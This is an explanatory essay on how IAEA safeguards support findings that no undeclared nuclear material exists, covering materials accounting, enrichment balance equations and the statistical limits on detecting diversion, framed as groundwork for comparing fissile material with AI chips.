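# Why fissile material permits verified absence, and which of its properties AI chips lack

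## What does the IAEA claim when it finds no undeclared nuclear material?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body created in 1957 and based in Vienna, uses inspections, measurements and records to check that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. These checks are called nuclear safeguards. Every year the IAEA publishes its findings on the states under safeguards. For some states, the finding covers the whole country, and it means that inspectors saw no sign of nuclear material that the government had failed to declare. Such a finding is hard to make because a few kilograms can matter and a country has many buildings where they could be hidden. Anyone who wanted to verify a limit on AI chips, the processors on which developers train and run AI models, would need findings of the same kind. Whether those are possible depends on whether chips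 share the properties that make such findings possible for nuclear material.

The legal basis is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. This agreement covers all nuclear material in all peaceful nuclear activities on the state's territory or under its control. The state declares its material, keeps accounts of it and lets inspectors check both.

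A state may also sign an Additional Protocol to its agreement, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places, including places where the state has declared no nuclear material. *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, from Hiroshima for Peace, traces the protocol to the stronger safeguards system that the IAEA has run since 1997, which was created in response to the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq.

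### The material, and how much of it matters

Fissile material can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. When a neutron strikes a fissile nucleus, the nucleus can split and release two or three more neutrons, which then split other nuclei. The most important fissile materials for weapons are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The number in each name is the total number of protons and neutrons in the nucleus.

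Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their small difference in mass, today mostly by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. This process, called enrichment, raises the share of uranium-235 in one stream and leaves behind a depleted stream, called tails. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) has more uranium-235 than natural uranium but less than 20%, and most power reactors run on fuel of 3 to 5%. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) has 20% or more, and weapon designers generally want around 90%.

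Plutonium-239 is almost absent from nature, and reactors make it as they run. A uranium-238 nucleus in the fuel absorbs a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, a reprocessing plant can separate them chemically by dissolving the used fuel in acid and extracting the plutonium.

The IAEA expresses its task in significant quantities. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which inspectors cannot rule out that a state could make a first nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. The last figure is higher because low-enriched uranium would need further enrichment, and some of its uranium-235 would end up in the depleted uranium left over. At 90% enrichment, 25 kg of uranium-235 is contained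 in about 28 kg of uranium, which one person could lift. At 4%, 75 kg is contained in nearly 1.9 tonnes. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal would take up about half a litre. Critics, including Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argue that the IAEA's values are several times too high, and the Nagasaki bomb of 1945 contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

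### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors check whether a state's declaration is accurate, which safeguards staff call correctness, and whether the state declared everything, which they call completeness. In its training material, the IAEA ties correctness to "meaningful assurance" that nobody diverted declared material, and completeness to "credible assurance" that there is no undeclared material.

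Suppose a government declares ten tonnes of uranium in a warehouse. Inspectors weigh the drums, take samples and find ten tonnes, so the declaration is correct. If the government keeps another two tonnes in a tunnel, the declaration is still correct but incomplete. Weighing the drums more carefully will not reveal the two tonnes in the tunnel unless they were taken from the warehouse.

For decades the IAEA worked almost entirely on correctness. Its inspectors looked for undeclared production at declared facilities, particularly research reactors, but did not try to establish that a state had nothing undeclared elsewhere. Comprehensive agreements were generally thought to give them authority only over what the state had declared. The agency now reads the same agreements as covering both the correctness and the completeness of a state's declarations. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) said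 its task under a comprehensive agreement includes verifying that "there are no indications of undeclared nuclear material and activities".

The IAEA must check that a state's declarations are complete, but this duty does not give it the means to do so. For a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, the IAEA limits its yearly conclusion to declared material. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's Board of Governors, calls Additional Protocols "indispensable" for credible assurance that undeclared material is absent.

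### The official wording

The IAEA uses standard wording for its finding on completeness. In the *Safeguards Statement for 2012*, the Secretariat (the agency's permanent staff) reported that for 60 states it had found no indication that declared material had been diverted and "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities". The *Safeguards Statement for 2015* has the same two parts. By the *Safeguards Statement for 2022* (2023), the Secretariat had added a clause between them, "no indication of undeclared production or processing". This covers the misuse of known plants, such as operators secretly irradiating undeclared uranium in a declared reactor to make plutonium.

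From these findings the IAEA draws what it calls the broader conclusion: that in the state concerned "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities".

The IAEA's conclusion goes further than its findings. "Found no indication" describes the result of a search, and it would remain true if the state had a hidden enrichment plant that every inspector had missed. That plant would falsify the conclusion that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", which is a claim about the whole country. The agency moves from the findings to the conclusion by judging that it searched well enough. Older wording made this step more explicit. For 21 states in 2004, the IAEA reported that it had "completed sufficient activities and evaluation and found no indication" of undeclared material or activities in the state as a whole, and it drew its conclusion "on this basis". The conclusion therefore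 depended on how much activity is sufficient. The current wording omits the phrase about sufficient activities, but the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) still ties all its findings to an evaluation of the information "available to the Agency".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a state has a hidden programme, and inspectors then search and find nothing. If their search had a 90% chance of uncovering such a programme and never raises false alarms, the analyst should now put the chance at about 0.5%. If it had only a 20% chance of uncovering the programme, the analyst should still put the chance at about 4%. The inspectors could write "no indication" in either case, but those words are more reassuring when a programme would be hard to miss. How hard it would be to miss depends on the material and the industry that handles it as much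 as on the inspectors' diligence.

The broader conclusion is still informative, because failure to find something is good evidence of its absence when it would have been hard to overlook. But the word "confirms", which governments and newspapers often use when they report the finding, needs care. Gulf News, in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, reported that the United Arab Emirates had received the broader conclusion for the fourth year in a row. The article reports the substance correctly, including the phrase "no indication" for undeclared material, and describes the evidence as the state's own submissions together with the IAEA's inspections and analysis. However, the head of the country's nuclear regulator took the result to reflect an "unwavering commitment" to non-proliferation, which inspectors cannot measure by examining material and activities.

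When the IAEA does not draw the broader conclusion for a state, the usual reason is that its search is unfinished, and the omission should not be read as an accusation. For 2025 the IAEA did not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine, because the war kept inspectors from verifying certain material that Ukraine had declared earlier. The European Union noted that the agency had still found nothing there that raised a proliferation concern.

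### How many states receive which finding

The IAEA's Board considered the Safeguards Statement for 2025 in June 2026. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026) tabulated the statement's results in *Publication of the IAEA's "Safeguards Statement for 2025"*. The figures for 2024 come from the IAEA's summary and a table by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), which accounts for the one state missing from the summary's categories.

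| Agreements in force | What the IAEA concluded | States, 2024 | States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities (broader conclusion) | 75 | 75 |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 61 | 63 |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | No conclusion | 1 | 0 |
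| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 31 | 32 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | The same, but only for sites that the attacks of June 2025 did not affect (Iran) | 0 | 1 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | No conclusion | 14 | 11 |
| Agreements on specific items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | Safeguarded material and items remained in peaceful activities | 3 | 3 |
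| Voluntary agreements of the five nuclear-weapon states | Safeguarded material at selected sites remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as agreed | 5 | 5 |

In 2025 the IAEA made its whole-country claim for 75 states, out of 138 that had both instruments in force and 190 where it applied safeguards. In the other 63 states with both instruments, it had found no diversion of declared material and was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared.

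The states without any conclusion are mostly ones with little or no nuclear material. They operate under an old version of the small quantities protocol, which dates from 1974 and simplifies safeguards for such states. The IAEA's Board judged in 2005 that the original text was a weakness in the safeguards system. The agency no longer draws conclusions for states that keep the old text, because inspectors cannot gather enough information under it to support a credible conclusion, even if a state has nothing to hide. The table does not include three NPT members that have yet to bring a comprehensive agreement into force, or North Korea, where the IAEA carried out no safeguards work.

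Iran's row shows that even the more modest finding, on declared material, can lapse. Inspectors could not verify material at the damaged sites, and the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, in *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), noted "with grave concern" that the material on which the IAEA could draw no conclusion includes Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA had measured that stock before losing the ability to go back and check it.

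The number of states with the broader conclusion grew quickly at first and then more slowly. It was 21 of the 61 states with both instruments in 2004, 32 of 75 in the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2006* (2007), 60 of 114 in 2012 and 67 of 121 in 2015. The share rose from about a third to 55% over that period and has stayed close to 55% since. Between 2015 and 2025, the number of states with both instruments grew by 17 and the number with the broader conclusion by 8. The evaluation that follows signing the protocol can evidently take years. States that receive the conclusion often keep it, as Japan has for every year since 2003. Morocco first received it for 2024.

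The broader conclusion also allows the IAEA to apply what it calls integrated safeguards, a combination of measures fitted to the state as a whole, under which inspectors can do less routine checking at declared sites. According to JAEA, 71 of the 75 states were under integrated safeguards in 2024. A mistaken broader conclusion could therefore reduce the checks that might later have exposed the mistake.

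### What the search relies on

The effort behind all these findings is small relative to the area they cover. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's totals for 2025: nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 24,000 verified seals and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Divided evenly among 190 states, that would be about 16 field verifications, five samples and 15 satellite images per state. But states with large nuclear industries take up most of the work, so many countries see much less than the average.

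No inspectorate could search a country building by building on such a budget, and the IAEA does not try. Yet it has been willing to make findings about completeness even for South Africa, which had secretly built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. So limited a search can support such findings only if a hidden programme is likely to disturb something inspectors already watch, or to leave traces where they know to look. Four properties of fissile material affect how likely that is. Fissile material is conserved, so any that leaves one place must turn up in another or have gone through a known nuclear process. It is scarce, because none occurs in nature in a form ready for a weapon. It can be produced by only a few routes, all of which run through a few kinds of plant. It is also long-lived, so inspectors can measure it decades later and compare it with old records.

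## Why must every kilogram of fissile material be somewhere?

A factory can turn uranium into a powder, a gas, a metal or a solution in acid without creating or destroying a single uranium atom. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around a nucleus but don't change the nucleus itself, which determines whether an atom is uranium-235, uranium-238 or plutonium-239. A state that had ten tonnes of uranium last year and has nine today must therefore explain to inspectors what happened to the missing tonne. The state may have exported it, put it through a reactor or let it go into waste.

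The material changes form many times on its way to a reactor or a weapon. Mills leach crushed ore with acid and extract uranium oxide. A conversion plant turns the oxide into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warmed and goes to an enrichment plant. Other plants then make the enriched gas back into oxide for fuel, or into metal for a bomb. The total weight changes at every step, because 1,000 kg of uranium makes about 1,180 kg of the mill's oxide and about 1,480 kg of hexafluoride. Nuclear accountants therefore record the mass of the uranium alone and, for enriched uranium, the mass of uranium-235 in it. Plutonium may likewise leave a reprocessing plant as a nitrate or an oxide and end up as metal, but the plutonium atoms stay the same.

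*Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards* (Pillay, 1989), a training manual from Los Alamos National Laboratory, bases materials accounting on this fact. For any defined area and period, closing stock minus opening stock must equal what came in minus what went out. If a store opens with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it must hold 550 kg. If inspectors find 530 kg, either 20 kg is somewhere else or one of the figures is wrong. Real balances never match exactly, because every measurement has some error. The same rule applies to a room, a plant or a country, as long as someone records what crosses the boundary.

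The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) treats this kind of accountancy as the fundamental safeguards measure, with seals and cameras in support. It compares the work to financial accounting but warns of vast differences. One is surely that nuclear material is conserved. A company can write a bad debt down to nothing, but a kilogram of plutonium is still somewhere after an operator writes it off.

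### The two enrichment equations

Enrichment changes no nuclei either: it only divides the uranium between product and tails. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), written for a class on nuclear energy economics, gives the two equations that follow. The first is for total uranium:

F = P + W

The second is for uranium-235:

F·xF = P·xP + W·xW

Here F is the mass of uranium fed into the plant, P is the mass of enriched product and W is the mass of tails, all in kilograms of uranium. The symbols xF, xP and xW stand for the share of uranium-235, by weight, in the feed, the product and the tails. Combining the two equations gives the feed that a given product requires:

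F = P × (xP − xW) / (xF − xW)

A 27.8 kg product enriched to 90% contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the IAEA's significant quantity. If the feed is natural uranium, at 0.711% uranium-235, and the tails contain 0.3%, the ratio of feed to product is 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 218. The plant therefore needs about 6,070 kg of feed and leaves about 6,040 kg of tails. Of the 43.1 kg of uranium-235 in the feed, 25.0 kg ends up in the product and 18.1 kg stays in the tails. Producing the feed from ore containing 0.1% uranium would take roughly 6,070 tonnes of rock.

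Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), points out that the equations assume only that the two isotopes are conserved and that losses are negligible. They therefore hold however the plant enriches uranium, whether with centrifuges, by the older method of pushing the gas through porous barriers, or by a method not yet invented.

The amount of feed needed depends heavily on how much uranium-235 operators leave in the tails. They usually choose between 0.2% and 0.4%, according to whether uranium or enrichment is cheaper. The same 27.8 kg of product takes about 4,890 kg of feed if the tails contain 0.2%, and about 8,010 kg if they contain 0.4%. Rounding also affects the result. For a kilogram of uranium at 93%, Holdren calculates 232 kg of feed, while the National Academies' *Physics and Technology of Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) gives 226 kg. Nearly all of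 the difference arises because Holdren rounds the uranium-235 share of natural uranium down to 0.7%.

Inspectors generally need four of the six quantities to work out the other two, because only two equations relate them. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) used the same equations to estimate South Africa's stockpile from outside. Most of the uncertainty in that estimate came from poor knowledge of the tails.

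### What a false figure has to match

Suppose the operator of the example plant hides the 27.8 kg and claims to have made only reactor fuel. *Nuclear Archaeology* (Fetter, 1993) describes how a state might do this by replacing the highly enriched uranium in its records with an amount of low-enriched uranium that would have taken the same feed and separative work.

Separative work measures how much sorting an enrichment task involves, and for a given type of plant it is roughly proportional to the machinery and energy that the task requires. Its formula is

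S = P·V(xP) + W·V(xW) − F·V(xF), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

and its unit is the separative work unit (SWU). The example takes about 5,360 SWU. The table compares what the plant did with two cover stories, both of which claim a product enriched to 4%.

| | What the plant did | Cover story, tails at 0.3% | Cover story, tails at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed (kg) | 6,070 | 6,070 | 6,070 |
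| Product (kg) | 27.8 | 674 | 816 |
| Tails (kg) | 6,040 | 5,390 | 5,250 |
| Uranium-235 in product (kg) | 25.0 | 27.0 | 32.6 |
| Uranium-235 in tails (kg) | 18.1 | 16.2 | 10.5 |
| Separative work (SWU) | 5,360 | 3,560 | 5,340 |

If the operator reports tails at 0.3%, the feed figure is correct, but the claimed product would have taken only two thirds of the separative work the plant actually did. Some of the plant's machine time and electricity use would appear unexplained. Reporting tails at 0.2% avoids this, because feed and separative work then both match what happened to within 1%.

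The storage yard holds 6,040 kg of tails at 0.3% uranium-235, but the operator's story would require 5,250 kg at 0.2%. The operator has to get rid of about 790 kg of depleted uranium, and inspectors who sample the rest will still find too much uranium-235 in it. The operator must also produce 816 kg of low-enriched uranium that does not exist, or invent a customer who took it. A real customer would also have records, possibly in another country.

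Tails alone do not show whether a plant made highly enriched uranium or reactor fuel. Fetter notes that 1,000 kg of tails at 0.2% uranium-235 could be left over from making 5.5 kg of highly enriched uranium or 220 kg of reactor fuel. The two cases differ in the amount of feed, which is about 1,006 kg for the first and 1,220 kg for the second. Natural uranium also contains a trace of uranium-234, which has its own balance equation. Fetter calculated that the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in tails is 10 to 12% higher if the plant made highly enriched uranium than if it made reactor fuel. The natural share of uranium-234 can vary by as much from one ore to another, so inspectors need to know where the feed came from to use this ratio.

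A state could hide the tails along with the product, with some difficulty. Fetter estimated that making a tenth of America's highly enriched uranium left 100,000 tons of tails, which looks several times too high. The United States later declared that it had made a little over 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in all, and by Fetter's own ratio of tails to product, a tenth of that would leave about 19,000 tonnes of tails. Even that amount, stored as hexafluoride, would fill some 2,000 of the large cylinders that American plants use, which hold about 14 tonnes of hexafluoride each.

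Invented figures will satisfy the equations as long as they add up. Fetter concedes that people who knew a plant well could write a consistent but false operating history, and that they could alter computer files more easily than old paper. They might have to make that history agree with records of mining, purchases, conversion, fuel fabrication and electricity, as well as those of the enrichment plant. The equations therefore expose a false account only when some of the figures come from things the state cannot rewrite, such as the contents of a cylinder or the books of a foreign supplier. Göttsche (2024), in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, argues for combining many such checks, so that a large falsification would have to agree with all of them.

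Göttsche also identifies an easier lie, which is to report production truthfully and exaggerate losses. The obvious claim is that the missing material went into waste, because waste is hard to measure and few people want to dig it up. Even honest governments struggle to measure it. In 1996 the United States estimated that 3.4 tonnes of its plutonium had gone into waste. Later assessments put the figure at 12.7 tonnes, more than a tenth of all the plutonium it had produced, although 3.7 tonnes of that was known plutonium that had been reclassified as waste. Conservation guarantees that plutonium written off as waste still exists somewhere, but inspectors can't conclude from this that it is in the waste.

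### Reactors change the totals

Nuclear reactions are the exception, because they change nuclei. A reactor splits uranium-235 into lighter elements, turns some uranium-238 into plutonium and then splits part of that plutonium. Radioactive decay also removes atoms, at known rates. A reactor's accounts must therefore record both the material consumed and the material created. Physicists can calculate both from the energy released, since each nucleus that splits gives off nearly the same amount.

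Fetter counts the neutrons in a reactor built to make plutonium. A uranium-235 nucleus releases about 2.4 neutrons on average when it splits. One has to split another nucleus to keep the reaction steady. Various materials in the reactor absorb about 0.4 without splitting, and uranium-238 absorbs the remaining one and becomes plutonium. The reactor thus makes about one plutonium atom for every nucleus it splits.

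A megawatt-day is the heat a reactor produces by running at one megawatt for a day. Producing it takes about 2.7 × 10²¹ fissions. That many atoms weigh about 1.05 grams if they are uranium-235 and about 1.07 grams if they are plutonium-239, which explains the rule of thumb that a natural-uranium reactor makes about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day. The National Academies give 0.9 to 1.0 grams for these reactors when operators remove the fuel early to get plutonium suited to weapons.

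A small 25-megawatt reactor, about the size of the one at Yongbyon in North Korea, produces 6,250 megawatt-days if it runs for the equivalent of 250 days a year at full power. At 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, that makes about 5.6 kg a year, close to the amount in the Nagasaki bomb. If the operator declared only 100 days, the declaration would account for about 2.3 kg and omit more than 3 kg. To support the lower figure, the operator would have to falsify the records of reactor power, coolant temperatures, fuel loading and any sales of heat or electricity.

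Alternatively, the operator could hide a whole load of fuel. Fetter describes a state that invents a history in which the reactor reached its present condition without being refuelled. The state would have to conceal the fuel it took out and the reprocessing that followed, and explain where the uranium for the replacement fuel came from.

Inspectors cannot calculate how much plutonium a reactor made from its energy output alone. They also need to know the type of reactor and the history of its fuel. In an ordinary power reactor the fuel stays in much longer, and much of the plutonium splits before anyone removes it. The National Academies give a net figure of only 0.22 to 0.27 grams per megawatt-day for such reactors. Spare neutrons can also be absorbed by lithium-6 to make tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that some weapons use. Fetter warns that inspectors cannot tell from evidence of how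 many neutrons a reactor produced whether it made plutonium or tritium. A state could therefore hide plutonium production by claiming that it had made tritium.

These calculations are also less exact than the enrichment equations. Fetter says operators' own estimates of plutonium production are typically accurate to within several percent. A 5% error is about 300 grams for the small reactor. A reactor a hundred times larger could make 250 kg a year, and a 5% error in that amount is more than 12 kg, which exceeds the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg.

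### Material that never enters the accounts

Conservation helps inspectors only with material that has some connection to the accounts. If a state builds a secret enrichment plant and feeds it declared reactor fuel enriched to 4%, with tails at 0.3%, it needs about 674 kg of the fuel to make 27.8 kg at 90%. The plant appears in no records, but the state still has to conceal the 674 kg shortfall in its declared stock.

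If the state instead mines, converts and enriches its own uranium in secret, none of the declared totals has to change, so there is no gap to cover. The secret plants still obey the same equations, and there are still 6,040 kg of tails somewhere in the country.

A state can get the same result by leaving old material out of its first declaration. Suppose it omits 27.8 kg of highly enriched uranium, the associated tails and all records of the feed. Every later balance will close, because the opening and closing stocks will be wrong by the same amount. Omitting only the highly enriched uranium would be riskier, since the tails and feed records would then point to undeclared product.

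Accounting also starts partway along the chain. The full safeguards procedures begin only once uranium is pure enough for fuel or enrichment, so they do not apply to ore or the crude concentrate that mills produce. Oak Ridge National Laboratory pointed out that conversion plants held a chemically pure oxide of natural uranium before safeguards began, and that a specially designed reactor could use it as fuel to make plutonium without enrichment. The IAEA has since started applying safeguards earlier in the conversion process, and the Additional Protocol requires states to report on their mines and mills. Both changes cover more of the chain, but they still depend on the state declaring the mine.

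According to the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), confidence that a declaration is complete requires an ability to collect evidence of undeclared stocks if they exist. The evidence is direct if inspectors find the material itself, and circumstantial if records or physical traces suggest that more exists at an unknown location. A hidden programme that took uranium or fuel from declared plants can leave circumstantial evidence in their accounts, but one that took nothing from them has to be found by other means.

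## How precisely can a nuclear material balance close?

Even at a plutonium plant where nothing has been diverted, the records never quite match the measured stock, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to the inside of the equipment. Inspectors have to decide how large a gap to accept as measurement error, and a state could try to divert less than that.

### The MUF equation

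Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between the stock that the records imply and the stock that the plant measures. In its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the IAEA gives the equation as

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the measured stock at the beginning of a period, X is everything added during it, Y is everything removed, and PE is the measured stock at the end. The book inventory is PB + X − Y. The store in the earlier example should have held 550 kg but turned out to hold 530 kg, so its MUF is 20 kg. A negative MUF means the plant found more material than its books showed.

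Each calculation covers one material balance area over one material balance period. The area may be a whole plant or part of one, but its boundary must be drawn so that staff can measure both the stock inside and everything that crosses it. At a reprocessing plant, they might measure the plutonium in a tank just after the used fuel dissolves and again when it leaves as finished oxide. The period runs from one physical inventory to the next, commonly a year. An inventory at a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment and resolving odd results, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005). That paper is a critical account by a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

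### Counting items and measuring bulk material

Most power reactors handle their material as items. Uranium arrives in fuel assemblies, which are serial-numbered bundles of sealed metal rods, and leaves years later in the same assemblies. Staff count the assemblies and check the serial numbers, so MUF should be exactly zero. Any other result means someone has made a mistake or an assembly is missing, and inspectors should investigate. AI chips are also items, although counting them introduces other errors.

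In the *MAPIT User's Guide*, a manual for accounting software from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Shoman (2024) writes, "No measurement, except counting, is completely accurate". But counting items accounts for the material only if the items still contain what they should. Someone could replace fuel rods with dummies without changing the number of assemblies, so inspectors also measure the radiation from a sample of the assemblies.

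Enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants handle gases, powders and liquids, which nobody can count. Their staff have to weigh the material or measure its volume, then analyse samples to find how much uranium or plutonium they contain. Material unaccounted for (MUF) at such a plant is almost never zero, and a result of exactly zero every year would look suspicious.

### Random and systematic errors

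Shoman describes each measurement with a simple model:

measured value = true value × (1 + r + s)

Here r is a random error, which changes from one measurement to the next, and s is a systematic error, which stays the same until someone recalibrates the instrument. Suppose a plant weighs 100 containers of 10 kg each on one scale. The random error is typically 1%, or 0.1 kg per container, and the systematic error is typically 0.5%, or 0.05 kg. Random errors make some readings too high and others too low, so they partly cancel, and their combined size grows only with the square root of the number of weighings. Over 100 containers they come to about 1 kg. The systematic error is the same in every weighing, so it adds up to 5 kg.

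Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives about 5.1 kg. Weighing every container four times would halve the random error, but the total would still be about 5.0 kg. Repeating a measurement doesn't remove its bias. To reduce the bias, a plant has to calibrate the instrument against a better standard, which also has some error.

The derivation in Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* applies this model to every term of the MUF equation. The result is the standard deviation of MUF, written σ, which measures how far MUF typically strays from zero at an honest plant. For a plant with one input, one output and one store,

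σ² ≈ I²(δR² + δS²) + O²(δR² + δS²) + C₀²(δR² + δS²) + C₁²(δR² + δS²) − 2·C₀·C₁·δS²

I and O are the amounts that enter and leave, and C₀ and C₁ are the opening and closing stocks. δR and δS are the relative random and systematic errors, which differ from one measuring point to another. The last term appears because the same biased instrument measures both stocks. If the two stocks are equal, the bias cancels and only the random error remains. No such term reduces the errors in I and O, because different instruments usually measure them.

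A plant with a large throughput therefore has a large σ, even if little material is inside it at any moment. If a plant measures 8,000 kg of plutonium coming in and 8,000 kg going out, each to within 0.7%, each measurement has an error of 56 kg. Together they give a σ of 79 kg, about 1% of the throughput.

### How large a loss sets off the alarm

Inspectors start by assuming that no material is missing, in which case MUF should follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. They choose an alarm threshold and investigate if MUF exceeds it.

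A low threshold catches small losses but also accuses many honest plants. If inspectors accept false alarms in 5% of cases, they set the threshold at 1.645σ, because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre. Now suppose that an amount L really is missing. The curve has the same width, but its centre moves from zero to L. For 95% of it to lie above the threshold, L must exceed the threshold by another 1.645σ. The smallest loss that inspectors would detect with 95% probability is therefore

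L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

An illustrative reprocessing plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, takes inventory once a year and has a σ of 1% of its throughput, or 80 kg. The alarm threshold is 132 kg, and the loss detectable with 95% probability is 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities of 8 kg each.

| Plutonium missing (kg) | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
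| 8 | 1 | 6% |
| 80 | 10 | 26% |
| 132 | 16 | 50% |
| 263 | 33 | 95% |

A loss of 8 kg hardly changes the chance of an alarm. To detect it with 95% probability, the plant would need a σ of 2.4 kg, which is 0.03% of its throughput and about 33 times smaller than a σ of 1%.

Inspectors cannot solve this by tolerating more false alarms. Lyman argues that people have accepted more false alarms in airport screening since the attacks of September 2001, and that nuclear safeguards should allow more too. But if inspectors at the illustrative plant accepted a 20% false alarm rate, the detectable loss would fall only from 263 to about 199 kg. The IAEA's glossary gives a stricter rate of 1% as an example, which would raise the detectable loss to about 318 kg.

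### The errors that real plants achieve

The IAEA publishes the relative errors it expects when different kinds of plant close a balance. The last column of the table below uses these errors and the 3.29σ rule to show how much material a single balance must contain for the smallest detectable loss to reach one significant quantity, taken as 8 kg of plutonium or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched or natural uranium.

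| Kind of plant or store | Expected error (σ) | Amount at which the detectable loss is one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 11.4 tonnes of uranium-235 |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 7.6 tonnes of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 486 kg of plutonium |
| Reprocessing, uranium | 0.8% | 2.8 tonnes of uranium-235 |
| Reprocessing, plutonium | 1% | 243 kg of plutonium |
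| Separate scrap store | 4% | 61 kg of plutonium |
| Separate waste store | 25% | 10 kg of plutonium |

None of these errors is close to 0.03%. With one balance a year, only a small plutonium plant can meet the goal. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) reports inventory differences of 0.5 to 1% of throughput at reprocessing plants. For a pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 800 kg of plutonium, that is 4 to 8 kg. Commercial plants can be ten times larger. Cochran concludes that a state could divert a significant quantity undetected from the pilot plant in about a year and from a large plant in about a month.

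Uranium plants measure more accurately, and the uranium they usually handle would need further enrichment before use in a weapon. Their size can still be a problem. About 190 tonnes of 4% enriched reactor fuel contains the 7.6 tonnes of uranium-235 in the table, and some fuel factories make several times that much fuel in a year.

### Miller's critique

The IAEA's numerical detection goals date from 1977, when an advisory group of safeguards experts chose a 90 to 95% probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity, with a 5% false alarm rate. Inspectors should detect the loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of either material in used fuel within three months, and of low-enriched or natural uranium within a year. The IAEA may allow more time in states for which it has drawn the broader conclusion.

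Cochran notes that the group offered its numbers as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and that the IAEA accepted them as such. He also considers a month too long. The IAEA estimates that a state that had prepared everything else could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, and plutonium oxide in one to three weeks.

According to Lyman, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 1990 that safeguards could not meet these goals at large bulk plants. Miller applied the 1% error that the IAEA then expected to Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which was designed for 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. With one inventory a year, the loss detectable with 95% probability was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. This is slightly less than the figure for the illustrative plant because the calculation implies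 a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year. Miller thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by the detection goals, both to keep the international system credible and to make national accounting strict enough to deter theft by plant insiders.

Lyman describes 246 kg as the loss needed to conclude with 95% certainty that a diversion had occurred. But the alarm threshold would be half that amount, 123 kg, and a loss of that size would trigger the alarm half the time. A government that feared exposure might be deterred by a 50% chance of detection, or even 25%. Accounting can therefore deter diversions well below 246 kg, although it offers almost no deterrent against the diversion of a single significant quantity.

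The IAEA recognised that accounting could not detect a loss of 8 kg at every plant, and for a time it judged balances against a looser standard based on what measurements could achieve. Its 1991 inspection criteria no longer included that standard. Lyman reports that some saw the change as a tightening of standards, but he suspects it also hid how weak accounting was.

Miller listed three improvements that could change his conclusion: smaller measurement errors in the chemical process, much more frequent balances, and better measurement of plutonium in waste. Lyman reviewed all three in 2005 and found little progress. His main evidence on measurement errors was that the IAEA still expected a 1% error at reprocessing plants in 2001. This is weak evidence that measurement had not improved, because the IAEA says it set the figure in the 1970s from operating experience at the time, and it has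 not revised the figure since. Its 2022 glossary still gives 1%, but also mentions separate targets for individual measurements, which the agency updates regularly.

Even in 1990, some safeguards specialists thought that a large plant could close its balance to about 0.3%. That would reduce the detectable loss at the illustrative plant from 263 to 79 kg, which is still about ten significant quantities. Miller's conclusion about annual balances would therefore hold even if measurement improved threefold.

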